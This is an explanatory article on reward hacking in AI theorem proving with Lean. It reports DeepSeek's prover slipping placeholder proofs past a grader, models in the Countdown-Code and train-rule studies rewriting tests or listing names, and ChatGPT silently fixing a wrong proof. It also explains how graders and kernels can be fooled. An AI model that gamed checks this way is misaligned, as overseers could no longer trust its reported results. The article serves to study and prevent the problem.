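In *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 finished all seven of their target theorems without a `sorry` or an added axiom. The project counted a run as successful only if it met this condition, so the result shows that the agents could finish the work but gives little evidence of what they would have done under a weaker check.

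*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects several measured rates of cheating on programming tasks. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. The coding company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on another benchmark came from retrieving a known answer.

Those figures can't be used to estimate a rate for Lean. The survey's examples don't include a Lean proof, and looking up a known answer can still produce a correct program, whereas a proof with a placeholder is missing part of the argument. Researchers could fairly easily make an equivalent measurement for general-purpose models by asking them for proofs, recording whether each one is presented as finished, and running `#print axioms` on every submission, including those that a grader rejects.

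## Why training and search reward a placeholder that gets through

In training, every attempt at a proof has to earn a score. Call the theorem's statement x and the Lean code that the model writes y. This is the reward that a developer wants to pay, next to the one it can actually pay:

```
intended reward:  1 if y proves x,            otherwise 0
paid reward:      1 if the grader accepts y,  otherwise 0
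```

The reward a grader gives usually matches the intended reward. When a grader rejects a real proof, perhaps because it runs out of memory, training loses a good example, but a model can't raise its score that way. It can raise its score if the grader accepts code that proves nothing, because that code earns the full reward. Ren and colleagues describe their reward as 1 for a proof "verified as correct", which matches the intended reward only if the grader never accepts such code.

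Missing a placeholder is an especially serious mistake because a placeholder can stand in for any proof. A grader that mishandles rounding, for example, would give too much reward only on problems that involve rounding.

### How one accepted attempt changes the model

DeepSeek trained its provers with group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the grader gives each one a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

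```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how well an attempt should have done. GRPO uses the group's average instead. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes this average as a baseline for the problem's difficulty.

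Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve. Seven end in errors, and one ends in a placeholder that the grader misses. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.3307. The placeholder's advantage is 0.875 / 0.3307, or about 2.65. Each of the other seven attempts gets −0.125 / 0.3307, or about −0.38, even if it is a nearly complete proof with a single misspelled lemma name.

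The advantages depend only on how many of the eight attempts the grader accepts:

| Accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. On a problem beyond the model's ability, this happens every time unless the grader wrongly accepts one of the attempts. The model can therefore learn from such a problem only through a false acceptance, which has the largest advantage in the table.

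On an easy problem the trick earns much less. If seven real proofs and one placeholder all pass, every advantage is zero.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then be 0.875 and −0.125, which are smaller but push the model in the same direction.

A single accepted attempt counts for more in a larger group. DeepSeek used 32 attempts per problem, so a single accepted attempt would get about 5.57 and the others about −0.18. Each training round covered 256 problems, or 8,192 attempts. A trick that occurred by chance once in 10,000 attempts would appear in more than half of the rounds.

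*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* also rewards individual tactics based on Lean's feedback, so a nearly complete proof could get some credit for its good steps. This probably wouldn't discourage placeholders on its own, because a tactic like `apply?` that closes the goal without an error would look like a successful step.

### How many attempts turn a rare mistake into a high score

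Benchmark scores have a similar problem, even if the model has stopped learning. Under pass@n, a problem counts as solved if the grader accepts any of n attempts. Suppose that a model can't solve a certain problem, but that the grader falsely accepts 0.2% of its attempts. The chance that the problem counts as solved is 1 − 0.998ⁿ:

- 0.2% with one attempt
- about 6% with 32 attempts
- about 23% with 128 attempts
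- about 87% with 1,024 attempts

With 100 such problems, the model would get credit for about 6 at 32 attempts and 87 at 1,024. Yet a random sample of 1,000 attempts would contain only about two false acceptances. Checking the accepted proofs makes more sense, since there are far fewer of them and, on these problems, every one is false.

The 0.2% is only an illustration, and the real rate would vary between problems. But the PutnamBench scores of DeepSeek's small model show a somewhat similar pattern. Ren and colleagues report that without reasoning, it solved 11 problems at 32 attempts, 15 at 128 and 23 at 1,024. With reasoning, the number solved rose only from 9 to 10 to 11 at the same numbers of attempts.

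More attempts also produce more real proofs, so a higher count alone isn't suspicious. The large model with reasoning went from 22 to 33 to 49 problems as attempts increased, and SafeVerify accepted all 49 proofs. The small model's result is odd because extra attempts helped it more without reasoning. On ProofNet, extra attempts helped more with reasoning (23.0% to 29.6%) than without it (21.6% to 24.7%).

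A search program has the same weakness because it also relies on the grader to determine success. Vamshi and Yang used the Kimina Lean Server as a "compiler reward oracle" throughout their experiments. Unfinished proofs could end up among their search's solutions without any learning, as long as the search produced some and the server accepted them.

### How DeepSeek trained its provers

The checker could wrongly accept a proof at several points in DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek-V3 first wrote proof sketches, and a smaller prover tried to fill their gaps. Ren and colleagues turned each step into two theorems, one with the earlier steps as assumptions and one without them, and added both to the training problems. They wanted easier problems because most attempts at the original ones failed and earned no reward.

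DeepSeek trained the non-reasoning mode by expert iteration. In each round, the current model attempted the problems that earlier rounds had left unsolved. If Lean accepted a proof, DeepSeek added it to the training data. DeepSeek then trained a better model on the larger dataset for the next round.

Expert iteration has no way to correct a false acceptance. The fake proof stays in the training data as an example to copy, and the problem comes off the unsolved list, so the model is no longer prompted to find a real proof.

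For the mode with reasoning, Ren and colleagues chose hard problems that the small prover couldn't solve whole but whose steps it could solve separately. They combined the proofs of the steps and added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make a few hundred worked examples. They trained the large model on these examples and on the proofs from expert iteration, then trained it further with GRPO. Early in GRPO training, they also penalized the model for leaving out steps from the sketch.

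Ren and colleagues used GRPO only on problems that were challenging but that the model could already solve. This should have mostly ruled out the situation in the worked example, where the model can't find a real proof. But if they used the same grader to decide which problems the model could solve, a problem that the model had solved only with a fake proof would have qualified.

The small model learned from the expert iteration proofs and from proofs the large model wrote during GRPO. It was then trained with GRPO as well.

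Ren and colleagues credited reinforcement learning with 13 extra PutnamBench solutions, but those came from the mode without reasoning, so expert iteration may have contributed more to them than GRPO. In the forum thread about the preprint, Kelly Davis inferred from its text that GRPO probably used only the mode with reasoning, but admitted to "reading tea leaves". Even if Davis is right, GRPO could have affected both modes, since they use the same parameters.

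Some evidence suggests that at least one fake proof got into the training data. The faulty miniF2F proof was for a validation problem, and DeepSeek collected its solutions to such problems during training. If the published proof is the one collected then, expert iteration would have added it to the training examples. DeepSeek hasn't said how many others there were.

### What the forum's explanations get right

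Auguste Poiroux's idea that the model used `apply?` to flood the log with suggestions was partly right. The tactic hid an error because of the kind of placeholder it created, and the number of suggestions made no difference. Poiroux also suggested that `apply?` could have been the model's only way to get unstuck on a step of a proof.

A better explanation is that the model used `apply?` because it was stuck. In the miniF2F proof, `apply?` closes a step that is false because of a rounding mistake, so no tactic could have legitimately proved it. In the first Putnam proof, it closes a step that amounts to the whole problem. A model that has to write something at such a point could easily pick a tactic that people use when they're stuck. DeepSeek's training encouraged proofs made of many small steps, which may have created more points where the model got stuck.

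But this explains only half the trick, because a model stuck on a grid of numbers has no mathematical reason to convert them into cardinals and back. In Lean 4.9 the conversion mattered because without it, `apply?` would usually have triggered the `sorry` warning and earned no reward. Selection during training would explain the pairing, since only attempts with both parts earned a reward.

The trick stayed rare partly because it needed both parts. Leni Aniva guessed another reason was that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough to "collapse its output distribution", meaning that the model still wrote many kinds of proof instead of settling on the kind that earned the most reward. Both explanations could be true. Attempts with `apply?` alone usually failed, so training would often have pushed the model away from the tactic. On problems with plenty of real proofs, the full trick had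 little or no advantage over them.

A model won't necessarily find the fault in a faulty grader. DeepSeek's previous prover, version 1.5, used the same testing environment and also learned from Lean's feedback, apparently without picking up `apply?`. The trick takes a particular combination, as Thomas Zhu showed after first writing on the forum that a model only has to write `apply?` once to discover it. Even so, one lucky attempt could have been enough for a model to start learning it.

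### Whether the model meant to cheat

The extra solutions are poor evidence about intent because they came from the mode without written reasoning, which leaves only the proof to inspect. On miniF2F, the small model's answers in this mode averaged 443 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 4,489 with reasoning.

Even the model's reasoning might not have settled the matter. In a reply to GasStationManager, Rute pointed out that nobody on the forum had seen reasoning for the faulty proofs, and that the model might not have distinguished the bad step from a legitimate one.

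The set-up makes deliberate deception less plausible. The model wrote each proof in one go from the theorem's statement, without seeing Lean's response, so it couldn't have noticed the warning disappear and decided to exploit that. During training, Lean's messages affected the model only through a reward of 0 or 1, which is enough to reinforce a trick even if the model has no idea why it works.

GasStationManager went further in a comment on Rute's list of tasks for DeepSeek, writing that any model trained this way will use an exploit it finds "because as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs". Saying that any such model will use the exploit is a little too strong, given how rare the trick was. The reason given is a guess about the model's point of view, and there is no more evidence for it than for an intention to cheat.

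The small model is public, so someone could learn more by asking it whether its own proofs are finished, or by telling it not to use `apply?` and measuring how often it does so anyway. If the model could reliably identify its fake proofs but still presented them as complete, there would be reason to worry that this is more than a bad habit. No such result appears in the forum discussions or in the audit by Vamshi and Yang.

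### Two experiments on gaming exact checks

DeepSeek's case is hard to learn from because much of the training is private. Two studies from 2026 reproduced similar behaviour in simpler tasks, where the researchers could compare the reward actually given with the intended one.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic game in which the model has to reach a target using each given number once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 works. The problem is in one Python file and the test is in another, and the model can change both. Training rewards the model if the test passes. The researchers separately checked whether the answer solved the original problem, but didn't use this check in training.

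They first trained eight models with GRPO directly. Only two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the game.

The researchers then gave the models that hadn't cheated worked examples before GRPO. OpenAI's o4-mini had written about 16,000, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This kind of filtering is common, but it kept the examples in which o4-mini had cheated, about 1.2% of the set. After GRPO, two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in over 96% of their answers in the final evaluation. Others cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever did.

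Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the share of bad examples mattered by training three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Larger shares generally made cheating start sooner. One model's final cheating rate was about 80% with all three sets, while another's was about 19% with the 5% set and roughly 50% with the 10% and 20% sets.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always changed the test so that it would pass. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through GRPO alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

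*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model can't modify the checker. The model sees descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker tests whether the rule gives each train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

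The researchers caught this by renaming the trains and rechecking the same answer, which still works if it is a real rule but fails if it only lists the old names.

GPT-5 mini took this shortcut on 83 of 1,000 tasks at its highest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and none at low. The smaller GPT-5 nano did so on 368 tasks, and GPT-5 on 4. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the easier half of the tasks and 458 in the harder half.

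Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Their comparison between models only weakly supports this, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Both Olmo 3 models were trained this way and took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training, took 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the stricter checker that renames the trains. With the ordinary checker, the reward the model received and the intended reward separated at around step 250, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stricter checker, they did not separate. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but the two runs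 differed only in the checker.

### What carries over to Lean

The result about the checker is the most likely to apply to Lean. GRPO learns only from the reward, so a prover gets no reward for a placeholder if its grader reliably rejects `sorryAx`. Lean developers are also better placed than most, because an axiom check brings the actual reward much closer to the intended one with little extra work.

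The Countdown-Code result about worked examples is relevant to expert iteration, which also keeps whatever the grader accepts. It suggests that a few fake proofs in DeepSeek's data could have taught the small model one particular trick, including its use of cardinals. But the share of fake proofs in that data is unknown. Also, both of DeepSeek's models learned from expert iteration proofs, but only the small one is known to have used the trick habitually.

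The cheating rates in these experiments, such as Qwen2.5-7B's 96%, are no reason to expect similar rates from a Lean prover. In the arithmetic game, a model can change the test on every problem, and in the train puzzles it can always list the names, while DeepSeek's model needed an unusual combination of steps and a particular version of Lean.

The effect of model size is also unclear. The smaller GPT-5 models took more shortcuts than the full one, which resembles the difference between DeepSeek's two models, but some of the smallest models in the arithmetic game were among the more resistant. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, whereas DeepSeek's extra solutions came from the mode without reasoning.

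The flaws were different, too. The arithmetic game let the model rewrite the test, and the train checker enforced an incomplete definition of a rule. DeepSeek's criterion for success was right and its model didn't rewrite the grader, but the grader treated a proof as complete when Lean reported no problems. The closest experiment for Lean would train two copies of the same prover on Lean 4.9, one with DeepSeek's original check and one with an axiom check, and count the placeholders in each copy's proofs. Neither study ran this experiment.

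Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks in both the training reward and the final evaluation. GasStationManager gave labs the same advice, arguing that it would be better to run slower checks than to discover a problem after spending most of the computing budget. This advice is stricter than Rute's proposal to use fast checks in training and slow ones on samples. For placeholders alone, an axiom check and a lookup of the theorem's name are probably fast enough to run every time.

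Developers can also test the grader before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing it, or feeding it many odd inputs to see whether it wrongly accepts any. For a Lean grader, files like `one_eq_zero`, `trouble` and `ghost` would be a useful start, although nobody would have known to include `ghost` before DeepSeek's model found the fault.

GasStationManager proposed putting false theorems, or "canaries", among the training problems, so that an accepted proof of one would reveal a faulty grader. Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove something obviously false, but thought it might try if the error was subtle. GasStationManager also worried that developers who throw away every model caught this way might end up with models that cheat only on the other problems.

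One version of the idea is to include both a statement and its negation, and report an error if the grader accepts proofs of both. Nobody has to know in advance which one is false. This could have helped DeepSeek, whose sketches sometimes contained unnoticed false steps, like the one with the rounding mistake.

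## What can still be gamed once placeholders are caught

Even if a grader never rewards a proof that depends on `sorryAx`, a model that can't prove a theorem still has a few other ways to get accepted. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), which is about agents that prove properties of computer programs, lists adding an axiom and weakening the theorem's statement alongside leaving in a `sorry`. A model could also rely on a calculation that the kernel never checks, or on a bug in the kernel.

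### Substitutes for sorry

Adding an axiom is the trick most similar to using a placeholder. `sorryAx` proves anything, while a custom axiom might supply only the one fact that a proof is missing, or the whole theorem under another name. An axiom check catches both without anyone reading the theorem's statement, provided that the grader rejects every axiom outside a fixed list instead of just looking for `sorryAx`. But if the model adds the same assumption to the theorem's hypotheses, it won't appear in the list of axioms, and the grader has to check whether the statement was changed.

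The fixed list should allow all three standard axioms even if a proof needs only two. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an article on a website written by instances of a language model, describes a one-line theorem about even numbers that depended on two standard axioms in Lean 4.35 and all three in Lean 4.36. The file had not changed, but Lean had started using a different library proof for one step. A grader that allowed only the original two axioms would have rejected a valid theorem.

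Proofs that use `native_decide` are harder to classify, because honest authors use it too. The kernel doesn't check these calculations, so a bug in Lean's compiler could let a false theorem through. The axiom check flags every proof that uses `native_decide`, though, and again nobody has to read the theorem statement to find them.

A grader can detect a changed statement by comparing it with a trusted copy. The Rust project in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* freezes the statement before the prover starts, then runs comparator on the result, so the prover can't make its own task easier. However, another AI agent writes the statements from a description in ordinary language. Freezing a statement doesn't correct a mistake already in it, so a person has to read the trusted copy at least once.

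Reading the statement won't reveal a fault in the kernel, because a faulty kernel can accept an invalid proof of a correctly written statement. The only automatic defence is to check the proof with a second kernel that doesn't have the same fault.

### Statements that say something else

Here is a definition adapted from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians using Lean:

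```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

A Lean statement can look like Fermat's Last Theorem and compile, but still be false if it allows zero. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake like this one is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement unless Lean has a bug. The opposite mistake is worse, because if a translation makes the statement too weak or gives it contradictory assumptions, the proof may be easy and Lean will accept it. *FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on grading mathematical proofs, lists dropped assumptions, reversed implications and altered quantifiers (words like "every" and "some") among translation errors.

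Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the subtler example of the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 always works. But a translator might write "smallest" with the library function `sInf`, which returns 0 for an empty set. Lean then accepts proofs of theorems about a number that the original text never defined.

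OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows a simpler version of the problem. Around 45% of its 722 papers came with some Lean code. By the Xena Project's count, this covers 290 theorems, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, only that the code went with the papers, and the post's author had the impression some formalizations weren't finished when the company published.

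One of the 38 is paper 194, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which the Xena Project calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. The file is in a folder of challenge files for comparator, the strictest checker available. A proof of the corollary could pass comparator, and a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the conjecture would still be wrong. Readers could easily make that mistake even though nobody gamed anything here.

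The number of checked papers is unclear. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) attributes to OpenAI a figure of 162 machine-verified papers, about half the number implied by the Xena Project's 45%. The two figures may measure different things.

An expert can spot a mismatch in a short statement in a minute. Other statements are much longer than they look, because the reader also has to check every definition they use. According to a Xena Project post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully.

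The author adds that the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes some sense because the theorem gives a complete list of certain objects, so omitting one by mistake would make it false and unprovable. But a list that mistakenly allowed too much would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof wouldn't reveal that error.

Language models can help with the reading, though their record is mixed. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. Hales counts the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues report that Lean users who looked at the results were far less impressed. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the statements in one book had been formalized, while Jack McCarthy put the accurate share at 0%. The project had checked the faithfulness of its translations mostly by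 asking other AI systems.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a more careful set of checks. A language model compares the Lean statement with the original, and the system also translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics to see whether its meaning has changed. The system also runs a numerical test and, once a proof exists, checks whether it holds only vacuously. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) records a result as verified only after the human authors confirm that the formal theorems match the paper's claims.

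*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that this last step can't be fully automated, because a program can only compare two formal objects. Before a program can check that a Lean statement matches an informal question, someone must write the question formally, and that version needs checking too. At some point a person has to judge whether the symbols mean what they should. The argument seems right, but automatic tests could still catch most mistakes before a person looks.

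### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a counterexample.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a soundness bug. For certain complicated data types, the kernel skipped a type check on part of the definition, which allowed it to accept a proof of `False`.

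On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof used both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs about a week before the report on the official kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

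According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug even against comparator, the checker the manual recommends, and users who also ran nanoda needed its latest version. The hosted version of comparator now runs nanoda by default.

Kumar published the disproof deliberately, and the release notes present it as a demonstration that one proof can exploit bugs in two checkers at once, so it is not a case of a model gaming its reward. Ordinary proofs could not trigger the bug because Lean's elaborator catches the bad definition. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. A prover is much less likely to find that method by accident than to find `apply?`.

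In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, a Lean developer, reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look like unprompted attempts. This is reassuring about kernel bugs but too broad for Lean in general, because nobody asked DeepSeek's small prover to hide its placeholders. That prover wasn't much of an agent, though, and may not have been "trying" to do anything.

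### More bugs, and more kernels

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. A week earlier, the developers had fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), that bug didn't affect comparator. After the Collatz bug, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a specialised AI system to look for more mistakes in the kernel and found several.

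Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsense proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The security company traced the problem to a low-level function outside the kernel that cuts up text.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, blames Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) because he thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds complicated data types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles these types directly, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel.

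Paulson also doubts that a second checker is worth the trouble. Lean stores complete proof terms so that other programs can recheck them, but he knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that the main kernel missed.

The first criticism seems fair. The second became weaker two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs Selsam found. Selsam found these bugs through a deliberate search rather than from bad proofs in circulation, so Paulson's statement may still be literally true. But nanoda's catching them is good evidence that a second kernel would help.

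Since then, Lean's developers have tried to prove that a checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, assuming that the underlying set theory is. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular. Compiler bugs could also still cause errors, so the developers made a second version in another programming language. People used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

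The remaining difficulty is size. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale that far. So the proofs that people are least able to read could also be the hardest to check with a second kernel.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. Either a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement would count. A wrong statement seems more likely, because better kernels don't prevent it.

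### Four questions to ask

The Xena Project suggests four questions for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean":

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A placeholder would show up at the third question, along with any added axioms. The fourth calls for a second kernel.

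Even the second question can be hard for an outsider to answer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

By mid-November, people hadn't yet answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though the Xena Project had no reason to expect failures.

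Artificial Wasteland applied the questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, and none contained a `sorry`. Two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. The largest problem, found with the first question, was that 13 statements on the website claimed more than the files proved. AI agents did that check, so they may have missed some. The sample is small and unusual, but the pattern is unsurprising, since Lean doesn't compare a file with the web page that describes it.

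### Whether the written proof is right

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth once it has passed these tests. The Xena Project rejects both the view that Lean code makes a paper definitely correct and the view that bugs and reward hacking make it meaningless. Hales, who cares most about the reliability of mathematics, is reassured that Lean's logic and standard set theory with some extra axioms can be translated into each other. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) make that connection more precise in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. A contradiction in Lean's logic itself would therefore be a problem for set theory too.

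Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean code proves its theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They object that people also treat the code as a check on the written paper, which it isn't.

To demonstrate this, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, which was a valid proof of a true theorem, but the original proof was still wrong.

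The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes paper also differs from the original, on a larger scale. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. Another has a different bound and proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean hasn't checked these parts of the paper, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

Suppose a model is asked to check a paper's argument, but the test is whether Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. The model then does better by repairing mistakes than by reporting them, which is a mild form of specification gaming.

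Their conclusion that the Lean proof is no evidence about the written one is a little too strong. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, which rules out one way the written proof could be wrong. But it's weak evidence about any particular step, so anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper should check that lemma.

They also prove that no program can tell, for every mathematical text, whether it is well-defined enough to translate faithfully. This doesn't rule out checking a particular theorem.

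### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and make three arguments against relying on Lean.

The first problem is with definitions. By Euler's formula, a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the result is 0, and mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids it covers. A formal proof can contain the same kind of mistake in its definitions. This agrees with the Xena Project's first question. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the formal proofs of the four color theorem and the Feit-Thompson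 theorem.

Their second argument is that the checker itself has to be checked. They are right that the Collatz case contradicts the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page, but several of their details are wrong. They write that users must trust the language model's reasoning, but the kernel exists so that users don't have to. They blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure, but its bug was unrelated to the kernel's. Another checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug, because its developer had copied that part of the design. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawn papers as evidence of a fragile process, but the three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code.

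They also worry that one false lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it. That could happen, but people can recheck a library after fixing a bug, and Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The third and best argument is that even a flawless formal proof gives a reader only one bit of information, whether it was verified. It doesn't explain why the theorem is true or give a student a technique to use elsewhere. Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief an appeal to authority and a poor replacement for working through the proof.

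A proof that nobody can read can still be useful, because it shows that the theorem is true. Many papers prove results on the assumption that some conjecture is true, and any proof of that conjecture establishes all of them. Grading also requires only a check that the proof is correct, so unreadable proofs are no reason to avoid Lean as a training reward. However, a high score shouldn't be treated as a measure of how much mathematics people have learned.

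*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) suggests that the 1979 argument was right that acceptance is social but wrong about which part of it would be social. By 2026, people trusted the kernel's verdict and argued about whether the formal statement was the right one. This description fits the OpenAI papers well, though "trusted" needs some qualification after the Collatz case.

Some of Lean's strongest supporters are cautious too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) want a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but are alarmed by calls to do it as fast as possible. They write that doing it badly would waste resources at best and more likely "do lasting damage".
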